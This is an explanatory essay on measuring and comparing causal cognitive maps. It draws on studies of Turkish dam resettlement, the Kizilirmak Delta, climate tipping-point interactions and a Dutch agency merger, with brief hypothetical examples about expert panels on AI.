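Turkey's State Hydraulic Works planned a 270-metre dam on the Coruh River whose reservoir would flood Yusufeli and all or part of 17 surrounding villages, affecting about 16,000 people. For *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Of Local People Impacted By Dam Construction*, Özesmi asked some of them what they would need. Twelve village heads and the head of a local organisation each drew a map with their wives, making 13 maps by 26 people. Özesmi estimated that the women contributed about 30% of the content. Since each couple drew one map, the maps cannot show where husbands and wives disagreed.

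Özesmi asked the couples what would raise or lower people's welfare during resettlement, and how these factors affected one another. "People's welfare" went in the middle of the sheet, and the couples supplied everything else. They marked each link as positive or negative and as strong (1), medium (0.5) or weak (0.25). Interviews took 56 minutes on average.

The average map had 24.2 concepts, 43.6 links and a density of 0.078. Özesmi then combined the 13 maps into one, with 97 concepts and 360 links, and calculated centrality for the combined map. These are some of the results:

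| Concept | Maps that include it | Indegree | Outdegree | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's welfare | 13 | 12.44 | 0.12 | 12.56 |
| Job opportunities | 12 | 2.92 | 1.23 | 4.15 |
| Construction of roads | 12 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 3.50 |
| Schools | 13 | 0.98 | 1.87 | 2.85 |
| Government support | 6 | 0.37 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| Advance payment for lost property | 12 | 0.19 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Tailoring | 10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.13 |

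Welfare has the highest centrality by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence of the couples' priorities because Özesmi put it in the middle and asked what affects it. The other concepts are more informative. Jobs and roads have similar total centralities, but reporting only the totals would hide their different roles. Most of the weight on jobs comes from incoming links, since the couples expected jobs to follow if other needs were met. Roads have mostly outgoing links because the couples thought they would bring other improvements.

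A factor's centrality also differs from how many maps include it. Tailoring appears in ten of the 13 maps but ranks 17th by centrality, while government support appears in six and ranks fifth.

Özesmi concluded that roads, jobs, schools and advance payment for lost property would do most for people's income and welfare. This conclusion rests partly on running the combined map as a simulation, which gave a different order from centrality. Advance payment ranks eighth by centrality, yet Özesmi reports that it contributed most to welfare. A concept with few links can still matter a great deal if those links lead to the outcome in question.

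Another of Özesmi's interpretations is less convincing. On average, 9.1 concepts per map had outgoing links but no incoming ones. Özesmi takes this as a sign that people saw themselves as subject to many factors beyond their control. That may be true, but the interview question asked for causes of welfare, so anything a couple named in reply had an outgoing link almost automatically. It got an incoming link only if they went on to think about what caused it.

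### Villagers and officials in a river delta

Özesmi's *Ecosystems in the Mind* directly compares groups in the Kizilirmak Delta, a wetland on Turkey's Black Sea coast where villagers and conservationists had argued for years over plans for a national park. During the summers of 1997 and 1998, Özesmi lived in villages and fishing huts around the wetlands and collected 31 maps: 15 from villagers, seven from officials of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), seven from government officials and two from owners of holiday homes. Özesmi first asked which variables were most important in the delta.

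The NGO and government officials named similar concepts, so Özesmi pooled them for a comparison with the villagers.

| Average per map | 15 villagers | 14 officials |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 21.9 | 16.8 |
| Links | 28.1 | 30.4 |
| Links per concept | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Density | 0.065 | 0.164 |

The officials' maps are two and a half times as dense, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015, one-tailed). But density also varies a lot among the officials' maps, with a standard deviation of 0.146 around a mean of 0.164.

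It is hard to say which group had the more complex view. Özesmi calls the villagers' maps more complex because they contain more concepts, and the officials' maps structurally more complex because they are denser and include more outcomes relative to outside causes. Both descriptions are based on the same 29 maps, and neither shows which group understood the delta better. Özesmi cites research by Klein and Cooper that found no correlation between the number of concepts in people's maps and the quality of their decisions.

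Groups in conflict do not always differ on these measures. Vasslides and Jensen (2015) mapped the views of four stakeholder groups on an estuary and found no significant differences in the average number of categories, the density or the complexity of individual maps. The groups could still have disagreed, because two people can each draw 30 links between the same 20 concepts without sharing any.

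### How the number of concepts changes density

Part of the gap between the villagers and the officials is simple arithmetic. Density can be rewritten as

density = (L/N) / (N - 1)

where L/N is the number of links per concept. If people draw two links per concept, density is 2/(N - 1). A map with 10 concepts then has a density of 0.22, and a map with 25 concepts has a density of 0.08, although the person has connected each concept just as thoroughly. To reach 0.22 with 25 concepts, someone would have to draw about 133 links instead of 50.

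The number of links per concept varies fairly little between studies, even when the size of the maps varies a lot. This pattern appears when Özesmi compares the delta maps with a map from an earlier study of a small business, and the dam maps fit it too.

| Maps | Concepts | Links per concept | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilirmak Delta, average of 31 | 19 | 1.64 | 0.112 |
| Yusufeli Dam, average of 13 | 24.2 | 1.76 | 0.078 |
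| Owner of a small business | 57 | 1.53 | 0.027 |

The dam maps have more links per concept than the delta maps but are less dense, probably because people connect a new concept to the one or two that brought it to mind and do not check it against all the others.

The effect can reverse a comparison between two maps. One couple at Yusufeli drew 15 concepts and 16 links, the fewest links per concept of all 13 couples. The head of the local organisation and his wife drew 35 concepts and 67 links, nearly twice as many links per concept. Yet the smaller map is denser, with a density of 0.076 compared with 0.056 for the larger one.

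Adding a concept can also lower a map's density. Suppose Ruth's map has 10 concepts and 20 links, and she then remembers tax receipts and adds them. The new concept creates 20 more possible links, so she needs to draw at least five of them to keep the density from falling. If she draws three, her map becomes less dense even though she has added to her argument.

In the delta, this explains only part of the difference. If the villagers had kept their 1.3 links per concept but listed 16.8 concepts, as the officials did, their density would have been about 0.08, half the officials' figure. The rest of the gap exists because the officials drew more links per concept and a few very dense maps raised their average.

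Combining maps distorts the comparison further. The villagers' combined map has 3.5 links per concept, the NGO officials' 3.3 and the government officials' 3.0, which reverses the order found in the individual maps. But the villagers' map combines 15 people's maps, while each of the others combines seven. Every additional person repeats some concepts and connects them in new ways, so links accumulate faster than concepts. If one camp of AI experts has 20 members and the other has five, a researcher should compare individual maps, or repeatedly pick five people at random from the larger camp and combine their maps.

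### Rating every pair or drawing freehand

The way researchers collect maps also affects how many links people report. *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) compared two procedures. In pairwise rating, participants judge whether one concept affects the other for each pair of concepts. In the freehand procedure, they draw the arrows that occur to them. Pairwise rating produced more elaborate maps, but participants found it harder and less engaging than drawing, and they considered the resulting maps less representative.

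The extra links have two possible explanations. Participants may hold these beliefs but forget them when drawing, in which case pairwise rating gives the fuller record. Or a direct question about a pair may prompt them to think of a possible connection, even one that plays no part in their reasoning. The participants' own judgement of the maps supports the second explanation, though they may have disliked the pairwise maps because the task was tiresome.

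Switching from freehand drawing to pairwise rating could nearly double a map's density without any change in the expert's beliefs. Suppose Ruth draws 24 links between 12 concepts freehand, for a density of 0.18. In pairwise rating she must also judge the other 108 possible links. If she sees at least a weak effect in one out of five, she adds about 22 links, and her map's density rises to 0.35. If Tom had drawn his map freehand and Ruth had rated pairs, a researcher could easily conclude that she sees the concepts as more interconnected than he does.

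Pairwise rating also keeps maps small, which raises density. Laukkanen attributes the usual limit of 10 to 12 concepts to the number of comparisons, which soon becomes too large for people to answer reliably. So maps made by pairwise rating will often have fewer concepts and more links per concept than freehand maps.

The choice of method had a similar effect in *Concept Maps to Assess System Understanding*, where participants described more relations when they drew concept maps than when they explained a system in words. The relations were no less accurate. However, participants could more easily describe in words how three or more things work together. Many AI experts have set out their views in essays and interviews, but a map that a researcher extracts from an essay will probably have fewer links than one the same expert would draw.

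*Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* reports a different pattern among fishing communities at Lake Victoria in Tanzania. People who used M-Tool, a program for drawing causal maps, included more causes than people in standard interviews, but not more links per cause. Their maps were therefore more complex by one measure but would tend to be less dense. People with more education also drew more causes and more links per cause, which may partly reflect knowledge and partly practice with diagrams. The same doubt applies to the officials in the Kizilirmak Delta, who may have been more used to drawing diagrams than the villagers.

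In Özesmi's delta study, three of the seven government officials drew their maps during the interview, and Özesmi coded the other four maps from the text of the conversation. This difference in method probably did not cause the gap with the villagers, because the NGO officials had an even higher density (0.177, against 0.151 for the government officials). But a comparison between the two groups of officials would be hard to interpret. Özesmi warns against comparing such measures across subjects or interviewers, since they depend on the length of the interview and the interviewer's skill.

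A difference in density between two experts' maps is weak evidence of a difference in outlook unless the same researcher collected both maps in the same way and the maps have about the same number of concepts. Even with a fixed list of concepts, two experts who are equally doubtful about a link may rate it differently, one giving it a 0 and the other a 1. Counting only links with a weight of at least 2 would show whether the gap in density disappears without these low ratings.

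### Why centrality hides opposite views

Centrality adds up absolute weights, so a strong positive link and a strong negative link count the same, a problem that better data collection cannot solve.

Nora, a third invented expert, agrees with Tom about everything except how AI's share of work affects the rules. Tom scores that link +2 and Nora scores it -2, because she expects firms that depend on AI to lobby for weaker rules. In both maps, density is 0.67 and the centralities are 6 for AI's share of work, 5 for the strictness of rules and 3 for bargaining power. But Tom and Nora hold opposite views on the question that matters most for disempowerment. Tom's map includes a balancing loop that could slow AI's advance, while both loops in Nora's map are reinforcing.

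Something similar happened in the Kizilirmak Delta. Özesmi calls the similarity between NGO and government officials striking and says they share nine of their 12 most central concepts, though the printed lists have eight in common, including agriculture, fish, law enforcement, political pressures and effective protection. Özesmi then condensed the combined maps into 12 broad categories and kept the 36 strongest links. In these condensed maps, government officials thought that social forces could improve the health of the ecosystem, while NGO officials thought that social forces harmed it. Comparing the lists of central concepts would not have revealed this conflict. However, the two groups may have been thinking of different social forces, since each category covers many concepts.

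A combined map can hide disagreement even more. Özesmi added the individual maps together with equal weight, so links with opposite signs cancelled out. If five experts give a link +3 and five give it -3, its average weight is 0, and the panel's most disputed link contributes nothing to the centrality of either concept. Calculating each concept's centrality in every individual map before averaging avoids this, because the link then contributes 3 to each concept's average centrality.

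Researchers can also add up positive and negative links separately. For AI's share of work, Tom's outgoing links come to +2 and -2, while Nora's come to 0 and -4. The separate sums show the difference, but the researcher still has to check the matrix to see that it concerns the rules.

### Choosing what to ask next

Centrality is more useful as a guide to the next round of interviews, because many of a person's other claims involve their central concepts. If Ruth and Tom have time to discuss only one of 30 concepts, it makes sense to pick one that is central for both and go through its links and their signs one by one. The researcher can also use indegree and outdegree to choose questions. For a concept with mostly incoming links, the researcher can ask which cause matters most, and for one with mostly outgoing links, what would change if it rose or fell.

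The measures can also show what one group leaves out. In the Kizilirmak Delta, animal husbandry was the villagers' most central concept, but it was not among the top 12 for either group of officials. The officials' lists included law enforcement and effective protection, which were missing from the villagers' list. This difference was closely related to the dispute over the national park. In 1985, village elders had visited Manyas Lake, a national park in western Turkey, and heard from people there how the park had disrupted their livelihoods. Özesmi names the fear of losing grazing land as one of the main reasons for the villagers' resistance. An official trying to understand that resistance could have learned more from the absence of animal husbandry from the officials' lists than from the difference in density.

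The groups also named different outside causes. Villagers most often mentioned pesticides, industry and fertiliser, and their top 12 included fuel prices. Officials most often mentioned the incompetence of the agencies that were supposed to protect the delta, followed by the NGOs' own inappropriate policies. Only three causes appeared in both top-12 lists: dams, wastewater from the town of Bafra, and market forces and middlemen.

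On a panel about AI-driven disempowerment, labour economists might place workers' bargaining power at the centre of their maps while security researchers leave it out. The interviewer could ask the security researchers what they think bargaining power affects. Some might have overlooked it. Others might answer that governments will depend on their citizens for other reasons, a causal claim the interviewer could put to the economists.

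## Strength and sign in climate experts' judgements of tipping points

Tom and Nora give one link opposite signs. A researcher can find conflicts like this by asking each expert for the sign of every link and counting the answers. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) did this with climate scientists in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change in a driver, such as global temperature, can produce a disproportionately large response. They asked the scientists how crossing one tipping point would alter the chance of crossing another. Researchers have since studied many of these links, so we can see which signs they now agree on and why.

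### Twenty links between five events

Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts completed an interactive questionnaire on a computer. The published analysis concentrates on five events:

- a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards (the "Atlantic circulation" from here on)
- melting of the Greenland ice sheet until the island is largely free of ice
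- disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would leave an archipelago
- a change of at least half the Amazon rainforest into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland
- a lasting shift of the tropical Pacific towards the conditions of El Niño, a periodic warming that disrupts weather in many parts of the world

Experts chose the events they knew about and gave a lower and an upper probability for each, at three levels of global warming. Nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities. A third of the others' ranges covered at least half the scale from 0 to 1.

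The questions about links were easier to answer. For each event they had selected, experts said whether learning that another event had been triggered would increase their estimate of the selected event's probability, decrease it, "increase or decrease" it, or have no effect. There are 20 possible links between the five events. Kriegler and colleagues also put these questions to experts who thought it inappropriate to give a probability for the event. The number of possible respondents still varied a lot, from 20 for links into the Atlantic circulation to 11 for links into the Amazon.

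Experts who had given probabilities for an event also estimated the factor by which its probability would change if another event occurred. Suppose an expert puts the chance that Greenland's ice sheet melts at 0.2 and thinks that the loss of West Antarctica's ice would double that chance. The factor is 2, and the new chance is 0.4. A factor above 1 means a positive link, a factor below 1 a negative link, and a factor of 1 no link. Experts who had answered "increase or decrease" could give a range on both sides of 1, such as 0.5 to 2.

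These factors are hard to compare without the starting probability. A probability of 0.6, for example, cannot double, because no probability exceeds 1. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that the factor depends on the starting probability and therefore on the amount of warming, but they asked experts for only one range per link to keep the question simple. Two experts might give factors of 3 and 1.5 only because one was thinking of mild warming and the other of severe warming.

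Experts can also reach different conclusions without disputing a link. Under severe warming, most estimates for the loss of the Amazon rainforest were above 0.5. The exception came from an expert who thought a more persistent El Niño was unlikely even in a warmer world. This expert may well have agreed with the others that El Niño harms the rainforest, and disagreed only about how likely a more persistent El Niño was.

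### Turning answers into arrows

Kriegler and colleagues drew an arrow between two events if at least four experts saw an effect and outnumbered those who saw none. Twelve of the 20 links passed this test. For seven of the twelve, the majority thought the first event would make the second more likely. For the other five, the majority expected a decrease or considered the direction uncertain.

This rule establishes whether a link exists before considering its sign, so an arrow can have little support for any one direction. Suppose that, of 15 experts, four expect an increase, three expect a decrease, two think it could go either way, and six see no effect. Nine see some effect, which is enough for an arrow, but no more than four agree on its direction. Kriegler and colleagues printed the number of experts behind each answer next to the arrow, so a reader can spot such cases.

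For the strengths, however, they printed a range of factors for each link that includes only the estimates of experts who agreed with the majority about the link's direction. In the invented example, the three experts who expected a decrease would not affect the range, so someone who used only the range would not learn that they disagreed.

Many modellers have relied on these ranges. Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2026), in *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, describe how the factors informed several kinds of models, and give the example of the link from West Antarctica to Greenland, which has a factor of 1 to 2. They also point out that the experts had estimated how a probability is multiplied, but earlier models misapplied the factors by adding the interactions to a variable for the state of an ice sheet or a forest. Lam and Majszak (2022) observe that research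 on tipping points and their interactions very often goes back to one of a few such surveys. A simulation based on experts' signs can show what those signs imply, but it is not independent evidence that they are right.

A model can at least preserve the uncertainty about signs. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* reports runs of a model of four interacting systems with 11,000 combinations of settings, which varied both the sign and the strength of the interactions.

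### Why variance does not reveal a sign dispute

The simplest way to distinguish disputes over existence, sign and strength is to tabulate the shares of experts who answer "positive", "none", "negative" and "don't know" for each link.

Ranking links by the variance of their ratings, which is the average squared distance from their mean, does not reliably identify the most disputed ones. The table shows why, using three invented panels of ten experts who rate a link from -3 to +3.

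| Ratings | Mean | Variance | Positive | None | Negative | Dispute over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at +3, five at +1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Strength |
| Five at +2, five at 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | Existence |
| Five at +1, five at -1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | Sign |

Every rating is 1 away from its panel's mean, so all three variances are 1. Subtracting 2 from each rating in the top row produces the bottom row. This doesn't change the variance, which depends only on how far the ratings are from their mean. But it moves half the experts across zero, from believing that the cause promotes the effect to believing that it prevents it.

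Reporting the mean as well helps in these three cases, but not always. One rating of -1, two of 0, three of +1 and four of +2 have the same mean (1) and variance (1) as the middle row, even though one of these experts disputes the sign and nobody in the middle row does.

To find the sign disputes among the 132 links, a researcher can sort the table by the smaller of the positive and negative shares. This number is 0% if nobody contradicts the sign and 50% if the panel is evenly split. For the 15 hypothetical experts above, it is 3/15, or 20%. Sorting this way doesn't show which disputes affect the experts' conclusions most.

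The researcher should also consider how many experts answered. If four experts each chose positive or negative by tossing a coin, they would all choose the same sign one time in eight, so agreement among four people is weak evidence of a wider consensus.

An answer like "increase or decrease" is worth recording separately from "don't know". It can come from someone who has no idea of the direction, or from someone who knows of two opposing effects and is unsure which is stronger. The second person can probably explain why other experts disagree.

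### Which signs later research supports

Wunderling, von der Heydt and colleagues (2024), in *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades*, reviewed models, observations and records of the distant past. For each link, they separately rated how far the studies agree and how much evidence there is. Their table covers 11 of the 20 links in the survey. A positive link here means tipping in the first system makes tipping in the second more likely.

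| Link | Sign and strength | Agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland → Atlantic circulation | Positive, strong | High | Robust |
| Atlantic circulation → Greenland | Negative, strong | High | Robust |
| El Niño → Amazon | Positive, strong, varies by region | High | Robust |
| Greenland → West Antarctica | Positive, moderate | High | Limited to medium |
| West Antarctica → Greenland | Positive, weak | Medium | Limited |
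| Atlantic circulation → West Antarctica | Positive, strength unclear | Medium | Limited to medium |
| El Niño → West Antarctica | Positive, probably weak to moderate | Medium | Medium |
| Atlantic circulation → El Niño | Positive, weak | Medium | Limited |
| Atlantic circulation → Amazon | Unclear, moderate | Medium | Medium |
| West Antarctica → Atlantic circulation | Unclear, weak to moderate | Low | Medium |
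| El Niño → Atlantic circulation | Unclear | Low | Limited |

The review's summary matrix leaves the other nine links blank, and a blank means "no (or an unknown) link". The blanks are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the zeros in Ruth's matrix.

The top three signs are about as settled as any in this field. The Atlantic circulation depends on dense, salty water sinking in the far north. Meltwater from Greenland is fresh, so it makes the surface water lighter and hinders the sinking. A weaker circulation then carries less salt north, which weakens it further. In models, the circulation consistently weakens when researchers add fresh water to the North Atlantic.

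The strength of that link is still in doubt. Nobody knows how much meltwater would shut the circulation down. Wunderling and colleagues also warn that models may underestimate the effect, because the eddies that spread meltwater are only about 10 km across, too small for most models to represent.

In the opposite direction, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would reduce the heat carried north and cool Greenland, which would protect its ice. The two links form a balancing loop. An expert who included only the first link would miss a process that might limit the melting, although the sign alone does not show whether the cooling would come soon enough to do so.

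Agreement can be high even when evidence is limited, as with the effect of Greenland's melting on West Antarctica. Most of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level, so meltwater from Greenland would raise the sea and help push back the line where the ice begins to float. Kriegler and colleagues warned that this link might need a second look, because a finding published after their survey suggested that the line was more stable than people had thought. Wunderling and colleagues nevertheless rate the link positive, with high agreement.

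The link from El Niño to West Antarctica has gained the most support from observations. At the time of the survey, only one or two experts described how it might work, and Kriegler and colleagues called the explanation particularly speculative. Researchers have since associated large surface melts in West Antarctica with strong El Niños. They have also found that floating ice shelves there grow taller but lose mass during these periods, because more snow accumulates on top while warmer water melts the ice from below. The snow adds more height than the melting removes, but less mass, so a researcher who measured only height could have given the link the wrong sign.

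Models disagree a good deal about the link from the Atlantic circulation to El Niño, although it is labelled "positive". Many show that a weaker circulation strengthens the Pacific trade winds, but they differ on how this affects the swings between El Niño and its cool counterpart, La Niña. The swings become larger in some models, become smaller in others, and in still others shift location without changing much in size.

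Part of this disagreement is about which effect is being judged. The survey asked about a lasting shift towards El Niño-like conditions, while many later studies looked at the size of the swings between El Niño and La Niña. Wunderling and colleagues also cite research in which a weaker Atlantic circulation cools the equatorial Pacific, which would make conditions less like El Niño. An expert could therefore believe the link is positive for the size of the swings and negative for the average state of the ocean.

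### Arrows that stand for opposing pathways

The loss of West Antarctica's ice could strengthen or weaken the Atlantic circulation. The meltwater would reduce the sinking of dense water around Antarctica, and the deep ocean's adjustment to this would strengthen the Atlantic circulation, probably within years to decades. More sea ice and stronger winds in the Southern Hemisphere might strengthen it too. But some of the fresh water would reach the North Atlantic, probably over decades to centuries, and weaken the circulation, as meltwater from Greenland does. Most models show either a slight weakening or a slight strengthening overall.

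An expert who draws a single arrow has to add these effects up. If a is the strength of the pathway that makes a collapse more likely, and b is the combined strength of the pathways that make it less likely, then

net effect = a - b

The arrow is positive if a is greater than b and negative if b is greater than a. Suppose one oceanographer gives the pathways strengths of a = 2 and b = 1, and another gives them a = 1 and b = 2. Their single arrows have weights of +1 and -1, so they appear to disagree about the direction of the effect. If each draws two arrows instead, they agree on both signs and differ by one point on each strength. (The subtraction only makes sense if a point means the same amount on both pathways.)

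Splitting the arrow turns a question about sign into one about relative strength, which is easier to investigate. A modeller can test how much of the fresh water reaches the North Atlantic and how strongly the deep ocean responds. Splitting can also reveal that one expert had never thought of the southern winds. In that case, the two experts disagree about whether a pathway exists, and a short explanation may resolve the disagreement.

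Both oceanographers could also be right, but about different periods, since the strengthening would probably come first. Newer research has specified the conditions more precisely but has not established a single sign. Bara and colleagues cite work in which meltwater from West Antarctica can stabilise the Atlantic circulation, depending on how fast each system collapses and how much time separates the two collapses. In other studies that Wunderling and colleagues review, enough fresh water in the Southern Ocean delayed a collapse of the circulation, prevented it, or helped the circulation to recover. A question about this link therefore needs to specify a time frame and how fast the ice is assumed to melt.

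The link from the Atlantic circulation to the Amazon involves a different kind of opposition, between regions. If the circulation collapsed, the tropical rain belt would move south. The northern Amazon would get less rain and the southern Amazon more, so the collapse would endanger the forest in the north but protect it in the south. It helps to draw separate arrows to the northern and southern forest.

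Evidence from the past supports the northern arrow. During the last ice age, masses of icebergs drifted into the North Atlantic and weakened the circulation. A sediment core from off the mouth of the Amazon shows that savannah spread into the northern rainforest during these events. Models generally project that rainfall would increase in the south.

They do not agree about where the boundary between the wetter and drier regions would lie, or what would happen to the forest as a whole. Wunderling and colleagues speculate that extra rain in the south might help the whole basin, because the southern forest contributes most to the rain that the Amazon generates for itself. Less rain would also fall in the present wet season and more in the dry season, and they consider the consequences for the forest unclear. Two experts could accept both arrows and still disagree about the Amazon's overall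 prospects because they weigh these effects differently.

Each split adds questions to the survey, so it makes sense to split only the links where both signs have support or where several experts say the effect could go either way. A researcher can ask these experts to describe how the cause leads to the effect, then send everyone the resulting pathways to rate separately.

Ruth and Tom, who may disagree about whether AI advisers steer voters or inform them, could rate a separate arrow for each effect. They might find that they accept both effects and disagree about which is stronger. They could then look for evidence on how often AI advice moves voters towards what its provider wants, and how often it corrects voters' false beliefs about a politician's record.

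## Finding the links behind a dispute over a merger

Ruth and Tom may dispute a dozen links and have time to investigate only two or three. They would want to start with the links that contribute most to the difference between their conclusions. They can't reliably identify these by looking for large differences in ratings or conflicting signs, because a disputed link may have little effect on the conclusion. In *Detecting and measuring crucial differences between cognitive maps*, Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman (2012) developed a method for finding these links and tried it on employees who disagreed about the merger of their organisations.

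They started from the objection that the distance ratio ignores what people conclude from their maps. It would place two people far apart if one saw many more advantages and disadvantages than the other, even if these balanced out in the same way and led both to the same conclusion. Two people with almost identical maps would be placed close together, even if they reached opposite conclusions because the one link they disputed was part of many of their arguments. Septer and colleagues make the same complaint about measures of complexity and structure.

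### Two inspection agencies and 22 links

In January 2006, two Dutch inspection agencies merged fully into the Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority (VWA). Staatscourant's *Wijziging Besluit organisatie VWA* (2005), a notice in the Dutch government gazette, identifies them as the inspection service for livestock and meat (RVV) and the inspection service for commodities (KvW). The agencies inspected different things but often visited the same companies. Management expected to raise productivity by combining these visits and adopting both agencies' best practices, but not all employees believed that productivity and quality would improve.

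Such doubts had some basis. The authority merged again in 2012, this time with two other inspection services. According to *Toezicht bij de Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit na de fusie*, a report by the Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), research in 2013 found that this merger had not yet produced the efficiency gains the government expected.

Septer and colleagues first interviewed ten employees from different departments and levels for one and a half to two hours each. They asked about the merger's main consequences, including any that the interviewee did not expect but thought others might. Six of the ten also drew a causal map on a large sheet of paper. Some interviewees said that employees had less responsibility since the merger, while others said that employees were under more control. The researchers checked whether both statements described the same change, found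 that they did, and treated them as one concept.

Seven consequences came up in at least five of the ten interviews: new IT systems, new tasks, responsibility, job satisfaction, collaboration between employees of the two former agencies, productivity, and quality of output. No other consequence came up more than twice, so the researchers kept only these seven and the merger itself, for a total of eight concepts. They chose 22 links between the concepts and tested the questionnaire on seven other employees.

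In 2007, a year after the merger, they sent the questionnaire to 247 people who had worked for one of the old agencies. In a typical question, respondents rated how their job satisfaction would change if their responsibility increased, on a seven-point scale from "strongly decrease" (-3) to "strongly increase" (+3). For the links from the merger to IT systems and to new tasks, respondents rated only how much had changed, from 0 to 3.

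The questionnaire received 151 responses, but the analysis covers only 94. Septer and colleagues do not explain the drop. A likely reason is that they coded "I don't know" as a missing value, and a single missing value can make a map impossible to score. If each respondent had an independent 2% chance of answering "I don't know" to each of 22 questions, about a third would have at least one missing value. The same rule might exclude nearly everyone from a panel on disempowerment, where labour economists and security researchers would each face questions outside their subject.

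These are one employee's answers. A dash means the link was not on the questionnaire, and a 0 means the employee saw no effect.

| Cause (row), effect (column) | IT systems | New tasks | Responsibility | Job satisfaction | Collaboration | Productivity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 2 | 2 | -2 | -1 | -2 | -1 | -2 |
| IT systems | – | – | – | -2 | – | -1 | -1 |
| New tasks | – | – | – | -2 | -3 | -1 | -3 |
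| Responsibility | – | – | – | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Job satisfaction | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Collaboration | – | – | – | – | – | +2 | +2 |

### From a map to a score

To find which links drive the disagreement, Septer and colleagues first had to turn each map into a single number for how good or bad the merger looks. The last four concepts in the table are the goals, which at least five interviewees had named as such. The calculation has three steps.

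It starts with the paths that lead from the merger to a goal through at least one other concept. The effect of a path is the product of its weights, divided by 3 once for every link after the first:

effect of a path with l links = (product of the l weights) / 3^(l - 1)

Without the division, two links at full strength would give 9 and three would give 27. The division keeps the strength of every path between -3 and +3, so a three-step argument can be as strong as a two-step one. A path is negative if it has an odd number of negative links, and positive otherwise.

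The next step is to average the effects of all indirect paths to the same goal. The average includes paths that a respondent considers broken, which count as 0. For productivity, the list allows ten indirect paths. Four run through job satisfaction, which this employee thinks has no effect on productivity, so they come to 0. The other six are:

- merger → IT systems → productivity: 2 × (-1) / 3 = -2/3
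- merger → new tasks → productivity: 2 × (-1) / 3 = -2/3
- merger → responsibility → productivity: (-2) × 1 / 3 = -2/3
- merger → collaboration → productivity: (-2) × 2 / 3 = -4/3
- merger → responsibility → collaboration → productivity: (-2) × 2 × 2 / 9 = -8/9
- merger → new tasks → collaboration → productivity: 2 × (-3) × 2 / 9 = -4/3

They add up to -50/9, and dividing by ten gives -5/9, or about -0.56. The employee's direct answer about the merger's effect on productivity was -1, which has the same sign.

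The last step is to average over the four goals.

| Goal | Indirect paths | Share of each path in the final score | This employee's total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 3 | 1/12 | -1.33 |
| Collaboration | 2 | 1/8 | -1.67 |
| Productivity | 10 | 1/40 | -0.56 |
| Quality | 10 | 1/40 | -0.76 |

The average is -1.08, so the employee's own causal beliefs imply that the merger did moderate harm.

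Multiplying weights assumes that a 3 is three times as strong as a 1. Septer and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers treat such ratings only as an order, so they use the weakest link's weight as the strength of a path. Septer and colleagues rejected this rule because it gives a path with weights 3, 1 and 2 the same strength as one with weights 1, 1 and 1. Their own rule gives these paths strengths of 2/3 and 1/9. A researcher who is unsure about the scale could recode the answers, for example by counting each 3 as a 4, and check whether the same links are still important.

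The scores had a correlation of 0.57 with employees' attitudes to the merger, so they account for about a third of the variation in attitudes (0.57² = 0.32). Employees expressed their attitudes by rating three statements, such as that the merger had led to a better organisation, and the average attitude was slightly negative. These ratings had a reliability of only 0.64, so even a perfect predictor would probably not have correlated with them above 0.8. For the separate goals, the calculated effects correlated with employees' direct answers at between 0.58 (productivity) and 0.76 (job satisfaction).

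These correlations do not establish that the beliefs caused the attitudes. The employees filled in the questionnaire a year after the merger, and those who had come to resent it might well have rated the links negatively for that reason. If so, changing their minds about a link would change their scores without improving their attitude to the merger.

### The agreement test

To find the crucial links, Septer and colleagues tested each link in turn. They replaced every employee's rating of that link with the group's average rating and left all other ratings alone. They then recalculated all 94 scores and measured how far apart they still were. By comparing the results, they could see where agreement would bring the scores closest together.

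They measured the spread of the scores by their variance, which was 0.277 before any agreement. The test covered 20 of the 22 links. The other two run directly from the merger to productivity and quality and are not part of any indirect path. The table shows some of the results, with ranks among the 20 links in brackets.

| Link | Variance of the ratings | Variance of the scores after agreement |
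|---|---|---|
| Merger → responsibility | 2.575 (1st) | 0.117 (1st) |
| New tasks → collaboration | 1.180 (joint 7th) | 0.190 (2nd) |
| New tasks → job satisfaction | 2.192 (2nd) | 0.205 (3rd) |
| Merger → job satisfaction | 2.133 (3rd) | 0.255 (11th) |
| Merger → collaboration | 1.782 (4th) | 0.253 (joint 9th) |
| Merger → IT systems | 0.528 (20th) | 0.253 (joint 9th) |

Agreement on how the merger had affected responsibility would have removed 58% of the variance in the scores. Employees' ratings also differed most on this link, so the ratings alone would have been enough to identify it. The other results are less obvious from the ratings. Ratings varied more for six other links than for the link from new tasks to collaboration, but only one of the six contributed more to the variance in the scores. The merger's effect on job satisfaction was the third most disputed link, yet agreement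 on it would have removed only 8% of the variance. Employees disagreed least about how much the IT systems had changed, and agreement on that would also have removed 8%.

For example, suppose a colleague gives the same answers as the employee above, except that she rates the link from the merger to responsibility +2 instead of -2. Her score is -0.33 instead of -1.08. Another colleague differs from the employee only on the link from the merger to job satisfaction, which he rates +3 instead of -1. His score is the same as the employee's, because all three think job satisfaction affects neither productivity nor quality. The distance ratio is about 0.03 in both comparisons, since each colleague differs from the employee by four points on one link.

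### Why the same disagreement counts for more on some links

Septer and colleagues explain their results by the number of paths each link belongs to. The list allows 25 indirect paths from the merger to the four goals. Eight of them include the link from the merger to responsibility, while only two include the link from the merger to job satisfaction. Changing the weight of the responsibility link therefore affects more of the score.

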